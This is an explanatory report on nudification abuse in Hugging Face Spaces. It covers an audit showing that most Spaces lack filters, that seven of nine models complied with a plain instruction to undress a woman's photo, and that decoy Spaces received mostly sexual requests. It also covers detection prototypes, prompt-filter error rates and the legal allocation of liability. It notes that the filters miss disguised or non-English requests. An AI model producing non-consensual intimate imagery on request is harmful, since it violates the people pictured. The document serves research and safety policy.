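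### The audit of Hugging Face's Spaces

Spaces are different because visitors use them on machines that Hugging Face provides. In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin published *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of Spaces for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Its three parts looked at the code of popular Spaces, the models behind them and what visitors ask for.

For the code review, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories of generative task on 25 June. They then had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produce pictures or video and look for any moderation. Only 3 percent, about 15, checked the finished output, typically with the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. None checked visitors' instructions or uploaded pictures.

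A Space without a filter is harmless if its model refuses abusive requests, so the researchers tested the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a single six-word instruction to make her topless, without disguising the request or trying to get around any safeguard. Seven of the nine models complied.

To find out what people ask for, the researchers published decoy image-editing Spaces, which accepted pictures and instructions but always returned an error message. They did not advertise the decoys as sexual. In one week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, which they classified using Google's open-weight model Gemma 4. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

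| Type of request | Published share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undresses or sexualises the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targets a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involves a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women were the targets in 95 percent of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Most of the non-sexual requests were mundane, such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph.

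The decoys received several dozen requests for sexual images of children in a week, but AI Forensics has published two different figures for their share. The audit gives 6.7 percent of sexual requests, which works out at 4.9 percent of all requests, or about 53 requests. A technical note the following month gives "up to 4.5%" of cases without specifying what the percentage is of. That would be about 49 requests if it means all requests, or about 36 if it means sexual requests. Rounding cannot explain either difference, but the researchers may have reclassified some requests.

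### How far to trust the figures

The code review is good evidence that few developers add safeguards, but the exact percentage is less certain. A Space can send its requests to an outside service that has its own filter, which would not appear in the Space's code. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not report how often GLM-5.2 made mistakes, and they left out private and gated Spaces. Many of the Spaces they reviewed may also have little need for a nudity filter.

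The test covered only nine models and examined one ability with one picture. It shows that undressing people in pictures takes no skill, since anybody could have typed the instruction, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many of the thousands of less popular Spaces can do the same.

The 73 percent figure is the easiest to misread because it counts requests, not people. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they cannot tell whether the 789 sexual requests came from 700 visitors or 70. The decoys' error message could have inflated the figure. A visitor who wanted a nude might have reworded the instruction several times, and each version would count separately. Someone who wanted a background removed might have tried the same words once more and left, and the researchers would have discarded the second request as a duplicate.

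Bouchaud and Semenzin call their 73 percent figure a lower bound because Spaces that advertise themselves as sexual would attract more such requests. That is probably true of those Spaces, but it does not make 73 percent a lower bound for image editing on Hugging Face in general, because visitors to an obscure new Space may not be typical. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse to undress people, so anyone whose request is refused has a reason to try a stranger's Space, while people with innocent requests can keep using ChatGPT or Gemini.

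It is also unknown how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. Some may have been AI-generated, and a few visitors may have uploaded pictures of themselves. The finding is still important. Even if the true share of sexual requests were a third of the published figure, it would be about a quarter of all requests, and a platform that lends out its GPUs for free should want to know that.

### Hugging Face's answer and the detection prototype

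Hugging Face told WIRED that there was a "gap" in how many developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and that it was working on the problem, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published on 30 July. The company also said that checking what visitors type and receive on every Space was technically impossible. Paul Bouchaud, who led the audit, had told WIRED that the company could "easily filter" what goes into and comes out of a system. Hassan asked Hugging Face whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, how many Spaces it had removed and how a victim could notify it. She requested answers by 20 August.

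A filter doesn't need to work on all 1.5 million Spaces. The company has a point about a filter that did, since a Space can run almost any program and the filter would have to recognise pictures and instructions in whatever form each program used. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) looked at the 55 top-trending image-editing Spaces and found that 83 percent used Gradio, a toolkit for building demonstrations. Nearly every application built with Gradio has a standard connection that other programs can use. Hugging Face has owned Gradio since 2021.

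Bouchaud and Faddoul used that connection to build a prototype that tests Spaces from outside. It sends a Space a picture of a person and tries to get an undressed version back. It then has to decide whether the result is both sexual and recognisably the same person. Face-recognition software such as ArcFace converts a face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of one person should give similar lists. A separate classifier scores the picture for sexual content. The prototype's logic amounts to flagging a Space if

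*similarity*(input face, output face) ≥ *t* and *sexual content*(output) ≥ *u*

where *t* and *u* are thresholds that the tester chooses. Both conditions are necessary. A nude with a different face is not an intimate image of the person in the photograph, and neither is a picture of the same person in a winter coat. If *t* is too high, the test misses editors that alter the face slightly. If it is too low, it treats strangers who look alike as one person.

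The prototype has found several Spaces that can undress an arbitrary person. Bouchaud and Faddoul give neither a total nor any error rates, so nobody can yet judge its accuracy. To measure it, they would have to manually check a sample of the Spaces it cleared as well as those it flagged. They acknowledge that nudity detectors miss images that sexualise someone without undressing them, which some visitors to the decoys wanted. They also acknowledge that the method fails when a user asks for a celebrity by name without uploading a picture, because there is no original face to compare.

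The prototype tests a Space's abilities in advance and doesn't monitor what visitors do, so it does not quite refute Hugging Face, which was talking about filtering every request. This is an advantage for a platform that promises its users privacy, because it could test popular image editors every week without reading anybody's messages, then ask developers to add a filter to any that fail. Deleting every Space that the prototype flagged would remove a lot of ordinary photo editors, because most of the leading models failed a simple test.

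### How often a prompt filter is wrong

Hugging Face's machine-learning and society team trained a small language model that developers could add as a filter. It reads an editing instruction and estimates the risk that the instruction asks for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes it as a minimal safeguard that should not slow a demonstration down. The team trained it with a thousand examples of abusive requests from a version of Grok, because large open-weight models had refused to write any.

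Unlike the prototype, the filter has published error rates. Hugging Face's *ncii-guard-v02* reports a test of the newer version on 980 instructions, 70 of which sought NCII. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it caught 60 of the 70 and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 910. Because the test included so few abusive examples, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 76 and 92 percent.

Whether these rates are good enough depends on who uses the Space. The table applies them to two sets of visitors. The first set uses the imaginary photo editor and makes 100,000 edits a day, 100 of them attempts to undress someone. The second resembles the visitors to the decoys, where about 60 percent of requests were such attempts.

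| | Ordinary photo editor | Space with visitors like the decoys' |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Abusive requests | 100 | 600 |
| Caught | 86 | 514 |
| Missed | 14 | 86 |
| Innocent requests flagged | 988 | 4 |

On the ordinary site, more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes, so it would make sense for the site to check the finished picture or ask the visitor to rephrase before refusing. On the other site, nearly every flag would be right, so blocking automatically would do little harm. Hugging Face advises developers to use the filter as one signal for human review. That seems too cautious for a free Space with no staff, where the alternative to an automatic block is usually no moderation.

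The filter would do worse in practice than in the test because it misses more requests when people disguise the wording, and it is designed for English, while visitors to the decoys wrote in 33 languages. It also cannot analyze the picture, so a filter on the output would still be useful.

A list of forbidden names is a much weaker safeguard. Civitai once blocked its own image generator from combining certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* found that the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities. A longer list would not help much on Spaces like the decoys, because more than 96 percent of requests to the decoys did not involve a recognisable public figure.

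The newer filter had about 31,000 downloads in a month, compared with 28 for the first version. This is encouraging, but the figure does not show how many Spaces use the filter, because one Space may download the same file every time it restarts.

### What European authorities have done

Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, Pharos (the French police service that receives reports of illegal material online) and Arcom (the French regulator of broadcasting and online platforms). On 30 July, the Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*. Neither the referral nor the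 examination is a finding that the company broke the law, and AI Forensics drew no legal conclusions.

Four months before the EU's nudification ban took effect, Stan reported the view that it would miss the point because tools that undress people need not be apps. That view is only partly right, because the ban covers AI systems, and a working Space is an AI system. The likely gap in the ban is hobbyists' free Spaces and the platforms that run them.

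The Digital Services Act may be more useful here, because its liability exemption for hosts depends on what they know. General statistics like those in the audit probably don't give a host knowledge of specific illegal content. A list of Spaces that failed a test, with evidence for each, would be harder for a host to ignore.

### What a platform can do about models it runs

Hugging Face can stop lending a GPU to any Space that fails a test. It could also require a filter on any public Space that uses its free GPUs to edit photographs of people, and build that filter into Gradio so that most developers wouldn't have to write their own. A developer could still remove the filter, as users of Stable Diffusion did. But here the modified program would be running on Hugging Face's machines, so the company could retest the Space, detect the change and switch the Space off.

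The rule could still allow other uses. An artist can generate nudes of imaginary people from a written description without uploading anyone's photograph. A researcher who studies unfiltered models could keep a private Space or apply for an exception. The rule would block some innocent edits, especially of beach photographs and paintings, but that seems acceptable for a free service.

Determined users could download the same model and run it at home, and others would pay for a nudification service. But many people presumably use Spaces because they lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves, so they cannot switch as easily as an uploader can move a file. Hugging Face could start with the few dozen most popular image editors and check how many still undress people a month later.

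## Whether divided responsibility leaves injured people without a remedy

Switching off a Space stops it from making more pictures but doesn't help the colleague whose picture already exists. If she sues, she may find that several parties contributed to the harm, that each blames the others, and that the worst offender has no money. How much she recovers then depends heavily on how the law divides one loss among several wrongdoers.

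### Dividing one loss

Suppose a court values her loss at $100,000. A jury puts 50 percent of the fault on the visitor, 30 percent on the site's developer for leaving out a filter, 15 percent on the stranger who made the LoRA and 5 percent on Black Forest Labs. These shares are invented, and a real jury might well clear Black Forest Labs. Suppose also that the visitor is broke and nobody can identify the stranger.

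Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share, so the colleague collects $35,000 and loses the rest. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from any party at fault. She would probably choose Black Forest Labs, which has the smallest share but the most money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a liability "cliff", because a defendant's potential bill jumps from nothing to the whole loss once a jury finds it even 1 percent at fault.

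A party that has paid more than its share can claim contribution from the others. Black Forest Labs could recover $30,000 from the site's developer, but not the $65,000 that the visitor and the stranger owe. Under joint and several liability, a solvent wrongdoer bears that loss instead of the injured person.

Many American states have adopted compromises. Some make a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50 or 51 percent. Others divide any share that can't be collected among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a case where shares of 10 and 40 percent became 20 and 80 percent because another wrongdoer was insolvent.

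| Rule | Site's developer pays | Black Forest Labs pays | Colleague receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Joint and several, if she collects from Black Forest Labs and it then claims contribution | $30,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several only for a party with at least 51 percent of the fault | $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Reallocation of uncollectable shares | $85,714 | $14,286 | $100,000 |

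Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a defendant who carelessly failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is also liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share of the damages. The site's developer was at fault for leaving out a filter against exactly this abuse, so it would owe the visitor's $50,000 share as well as its own $30,000. Not every state follows this rule.

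All of these rules apply only to parties that are liable in the first place, so if Section 230 protects the platform, the colleague gets nothing from the platform. Many states also let a jury assign fault to people who are not in court, which gives a defendant under proportionate liability a good reason to blame someone who cannot be found.

Unlike contribution, an indemnity such as the one in Meta's Llama 4 licence moves the whole cost to another party. If the site's developer had given Black Forest Labs an indemnity, the company could claim back everything it had paid the colleague, provided the developer could afford it. Nguyen and colleagues leave the split between a model's developer and its deployer largely to contract law, because they expect both to be corporations that can bargain. That expectation is realistic for Microsoft and OpenAI, but people who download open weights can usually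 only accept or refuse a standard licence, and the stranger who published the LoRA has made no promises to anyone.

### Where jurors put the blame for an AI

The percentages also depend on what jurors think of the AI. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, including one about deleted business data and one about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI system. They then divided it again after learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault.

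About 36 percent of participants blamed the AI in at least one of their two cases. When they had to reassign the AI's share, they gave part of it to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers. That count overstates the problem, because scaling up the other three shares in proportion also moves some blame onto the victim. The victim or the user received more than proportional scaling would give them in 26 of 95 answers, and the victim did in 13.

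One participant raised the victim's share from 10 to 25 percent. In a state that reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, a victim with $100,000 in damages would then receive $75,000 instead of $90,000. In the few states where any fault by the victim defeats a negligence claim, she would receive nothing at either percentage. The colleague did nothing wrong, but a defendant might suggest that she should not have posted her photograph. In the kidnapping case, the victim's online videos had made the voice cloning possible.

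The participants worked alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. The cases involved only unintentional harm, and none included a separate fine-tuner or hosting platform. The experiment is therefore modest evidence about open models, but it suggests that jurors may still blame an autonomous AI even when a law such as California's AB 316 stops defendants from doing so.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They see little risk that juries would distort their findings to defeat the exception, because telling study participants about such rules rarely moved the participants' percentages across a threshold. The proposal would help the colleague against the site's developer, but not against someone who only published weights.

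### How far each party can see

Even a careful party may not know enough to prevent the harm. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties they deal with, but it knows little about anyone further away.

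Divided responsibility undermines laws that require companies to assess risks in advance. To do this properly, a company needs to know both how the model was built and how people will use it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody has enough knowledge or control of both to assess the risks reliably.

They were writing mainly about AI sold as an online service, where every request passes between two businesses with a contract. The horizon can be even closer with open weights, since the stranger cannot see the photo editor only one step away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes a similar point about Chinese models, which people can download, adapt, rename and build into other products without disclosing where they came from. System prompts have the same problem when several companies each add one, because each company can see only its own (*Position is Power*, 2025).

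Cobbe and colleagues suggest extending how far companies can see along the supply chain by tracking data between them or requiring AI services to check who their customers are and what they intend to do. They acknowledge that customer checks reveal only a step or two of the chain. They also argue that some of the ignorance is convenient for providers, who write contracts that keep control of a service while disclaiming responsibility for what is done with it. The developer of an open model gives up much of that control, which makes a disclaimer easier to defend, but it still knows more about the model's training than anyone else.

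Good documentation could pass this knowledge to people who would otherwise lack it, but most open models have very little. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024. Only 15.9 percent had any documented evaluation, and 2.2 percent, or about 10,000 models, had any information on risks or limitations. The study excluded placeholder text inserted by software, such as "More information needed".

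Individuals had contributed almost 88 percent of the models, which helps to explain the gap, since larger teams were more likely to document risks. In a smaller sample of 7,092 models with open training data, the odds of documenting risks were about two and a half times as high for developers who reported evaluations as for those who didn't. Models for medicine or finance were no more likely than others to have their risks documented.

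Among 789 language models on a popular leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy was associated with 53 percent lower odds that the model's risks were documented. Companies were also less likely than individuals to document risks, after allowing for other differences. Chakraborti and colleagues think competition for rankings may distract developers from safety. That is plausible, but they found only an association.

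The 2.2 percent figure counts every model equally, including hundreds of thousands that hardly anyone uses. Only about 5 percent of the models supported an application on Hugging Face. An operator who chooses a well-known base model will probably find better documentation than the average suggests, but one who adds a LoRA from a pseudonymous publisher may find none.

If the LoRA came without a warning, the colleague could argue that the stranger should have provided one, but the site's developer could argue that nobody warned it of the danger. A written warning would also prove that the stranger knew of the danger. If the law punishes known risks much more severely than risks nobody looked for, it will discourage people from testing and documenting what they find.

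### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Under Calabresi's principle, liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, which is not always the base model's developer. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a version of this rule that draws on the economist Steven Shavell. They warn that any party with no liability will invest too little in prevention.

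In an example with invented figures, an image-editing application causes expected harm of 1,000 a year. The base model's developer could spend 300 on filtering its training data and cut the harm by 40 percent. The host could spend 50 on checking LoRAs and cut it by 50 percent. The operator could spend 10 on an output filter and cut it by 80 percent. The total cost to society is the parties' spending plus the remaining harm.

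The total is 900 if only the developer acts, 550 if only the host acts and 210 if only the operator acts. The operator can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, so a court that had to choose one party should choose the operator.

Now suppose half the harm comes through operators beyond the law's reach, who install no filter. Reachable operators cut their half of the harm from 500 to 100, but the other 500 remains, so the total rises to 610. Adding the host helps because it can remove a LoRA before either kind of operator downloads it:

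60 + (500 × 0.5 × 0.2) + (500 × 0.5) = 360

The 60 is what the host and the operators spend, the middle term is the harm that reachable operators still cause, and the last term is the harm that unreachable operators cause.

| Who takes precautions, if half the harm is beyond reach | Spending | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10 | 600 | 610 |
| Host and operator | 60 | 300 | 360 |
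| Developer, host and operator | 360 | 180 | 540 |
| The same three, with the developer's cost shared across ten applications | 90 | 180 | 270 |

With only one application, adding the developer means spending 300 to prevent another 120 of harm. But the same filtering serves every application built on the model. If ten similar applications share the cost, each bears 30 and its total falls to 270. Filtering is worthwhile here once three applications share it. Popular base models support far more than three, so it is reasonable to expect their developers to take precautions, though this is a poor argument for demanding the same from someone whose model has a single user.

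The calculation assumes that each precaution removes the same percentage of whatever harm the others leave, but in practice precautions may overlap. If the host removes only LoRAs whose pictures the operator's filter would have caught anyway, the total for host and operator is 410 instead of 360. That is still much better than 610, because the host's checks also reach operators the law cannot reach.

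The case for the developer is less robust. If LoRAs can undo most of the developer's filtering, so that the filtering prevents only 10 percent of the remaining harm, the shared cost of 30 reduces harm by 30. Like the other percentages, this one would have to come from experiments, and nobody has measured all three precautions on the same application.

The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply also need not be the one that pays compensation. A regulator could threaten the host with a fine to make it spend 50 on prevention, without making it liable for every picture. There would then be fewer victims, but they would have just as much difficulty finding someone to pay them.

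### Defendants who are anonymous, broke or abroad

A claimant in the United States can sue an unidentified fine-tuner as "John Doe" and ask the court to order a platform to disclose the person's account details. Those details may be only a disposable email address and an old IP address. If the platform requires no proof of identity and has deleted its logs, the claim may be unable to proceed, even where the law on fine-tuners' liability is clear.

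Even when it is clear who is responsible, an injured person may go uncompensated because the responsible party can't pay. Limited assets also weaken the incentive to be careful. A company with $20,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so it has little financial reason to spend $30,000 to prevent a $100,000 loss. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Making one-person operators liable for larger sums does not solve it.

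Claimants face further difficulties when the developer is abroad. An American court needs jurisdiction over a foreign company, and publishing weights for the whole world may not be enough of a connection with the claimant's state. A claimant who wins still has to persuade a court in the developer's country to enforce the judgment. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly avoids these problems by letting people claim against the importer of a foreign product, if there is one.

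American companies' use of Chinese models shows how responsibility might be divided in practice. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a congressional investigation found Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor using Chinese open weights. According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each.

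If one of these models gave an Airbnb guest dangerous advice, the guest could bring a claim against Airbnb, a large American company that chose the model, customised it and runs it, without having to find Alibaba. But Airbnb might have trouble passing the cost on to the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash both told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, so neither had a negotiated contract that could include an indemnity. This may change for the biggest users, because the House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

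A victim is worse off when a small operator uses the same weights, because the victim may be unable to recover damages from either the operator or the developer. The lawmakers, whose concern was national security, also recommended an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in an AI product. The list would help an injured person learn whose model was involved, but the model's developer might still have no assets or presence in the United States.

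### Allocating liability by layer or intention

Several proposals would divide responsibility more precisely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering who controls each layer of an AI system and holding the controller of the layer that failed responsible. The proposal is for AI agents that act for businesses, where a company could refuse to deal with any unregistered agent. A register would be less useful for the photo editor, because the stranger has no reason to sign up and some harmful behaviour comes from a combination of layers, none of which fails alone.

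Reed and colleagues consider it incoherent to put responsibility for a jointly produced outcome on one member of the chain. They would divide it according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the responsibility of the business that uses the AI. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that human and AI contributions can become too entangled to trace, and proposes allocating responsibility by outcomes and prior control instead. Giving up on tracing contributions seems premature for an image model, since an investigator who has the files can switch the LoRA off and see what changes.

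Colorado has enacted a narrow form of layered liability. *Senate Bill 26-189* divides fault between developers and deployers when an automated tool materially influences an important decision, such as whether to hire someone, and the decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination laws. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to by contract. The law creates no new joint and several liability, and it voids some contract terms that would make one party cover damages caused by the other's conduct. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the National Law Review, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

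The colleague could not use this law, because making a fake nude is not a decision about employment, housing or anything similar. The law also shows the risk of dividing responsibility precisely. If an employer uses general-purpose weights to reject job applicants, the developer can answer that it never intended or advertised that use. The applicant can still sue the employer, who usually has money, but under the same rule, a victim of abusive image editing would often have only a hobbyist to sue.

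*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides responsibility by human intention across five layers: the objective someone sets for the model, its training, its deployment, the user's request and the continuing duty to watch for harm. The more specifically a party intended the harmful output, or the more clearly it should have foreseen that kind of harm, the greater its share. Hilbert compares a model's developer to the maker of a die, who chooses the odds but not the result of each roll.

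On this approach, the visitor is primarily responsible because he asked for that picture of that woman. The stranger's share depends on what the LoRA was for, the site's developer is responsible for missing safeguards, and Black Forest Labs is responsible for foreseeable model abilities it failed to limit. This matches most people's sense of blame fairly well, but Hilbert gives no method for turning intentions into percentages, and his table of layers doesn't list fine-tuners or hosting platforms separately.

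It would also assign the largest share to the visitor, who is often the person least able to pay. Hilbert accepts joint and several liability where nobody can separate the parties' contributions to a harm. Without that rule, a fairer division of blame could leave the colleague with less money.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Another approach is to shift more of the burden of proof to defendants. Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms, suggests presuming a defect when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

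He also points to the American "superfund" law on cleaning up polluted land, under which courts can make one polluter pay for an entire clean-up unless it shows a reasonable basis for dividing the damage. In the photo editor's case, the colleague would show that the site produced the picture, and each defendant would have to show how little it had contributed.

This presumption is reasonable for the site's developer, which chose the LoRA and can keep records of what it ran, and it would give the developer a reason to keep them. It is harsher on Black Forest Labs, which cannot test a LoRA that the site has deleted. A fair version would make each party prove only what it could reasonably have recorded or tested. Even then, the presumption would not help an injured person collect money from an anonymous or bankrupt defendant.

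### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance would help when an operator is insolvent. If anyone selling an image editor had to carry $1 million of cover, the colleague could collect from the insurer, and a company that installed an output filter might pay a lower premium. But premiums could drive out small operators, insurers generally refuse to cover a customer's own deliberate abuse, and an anonymous hobbyist would not buy a policy.

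A compensation fund can pay injured people even when they have nobody to sue. Hilbert describes two American models. A tax on each vaccine dose funds compensation for people with certain injuries, and all nuclear operators contribute to a shared pool. About 60 percent of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay the colleague once she showed that the picture was a synthetic nude of her, without anyone having to determine which layer was responsible.

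The difficulty with a compensation fund is deciding who would pay into it. A levy can be added to the price of each vaccine dose, but open weights are usually free to download. Lawmakers could instead charge companies that sell inference or rent out GPUs, or developers above a certain revenue. A 1 percent levy on $5 billion of such sales would cover payments of $50,000 each to 1,000 people in a year, but much of the money would come from businesses that had never helped anyone make an abusive picture.

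A flat levy also gives a careless company no reason to improve, since it pays the same as a careful one. The fund should therefore be able to sue wrongdoers for what it has paid out and charge more to services that keep failing safety tests. Hilbert sees such funds as a complement to liability based on fault. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) treats compensation as one of several responses to harm, including repairing the system and preventing a recurrence. The colleague may care more about having the picture removed than about the money, and for that she still needs whoever hosts the copies to cooperate.
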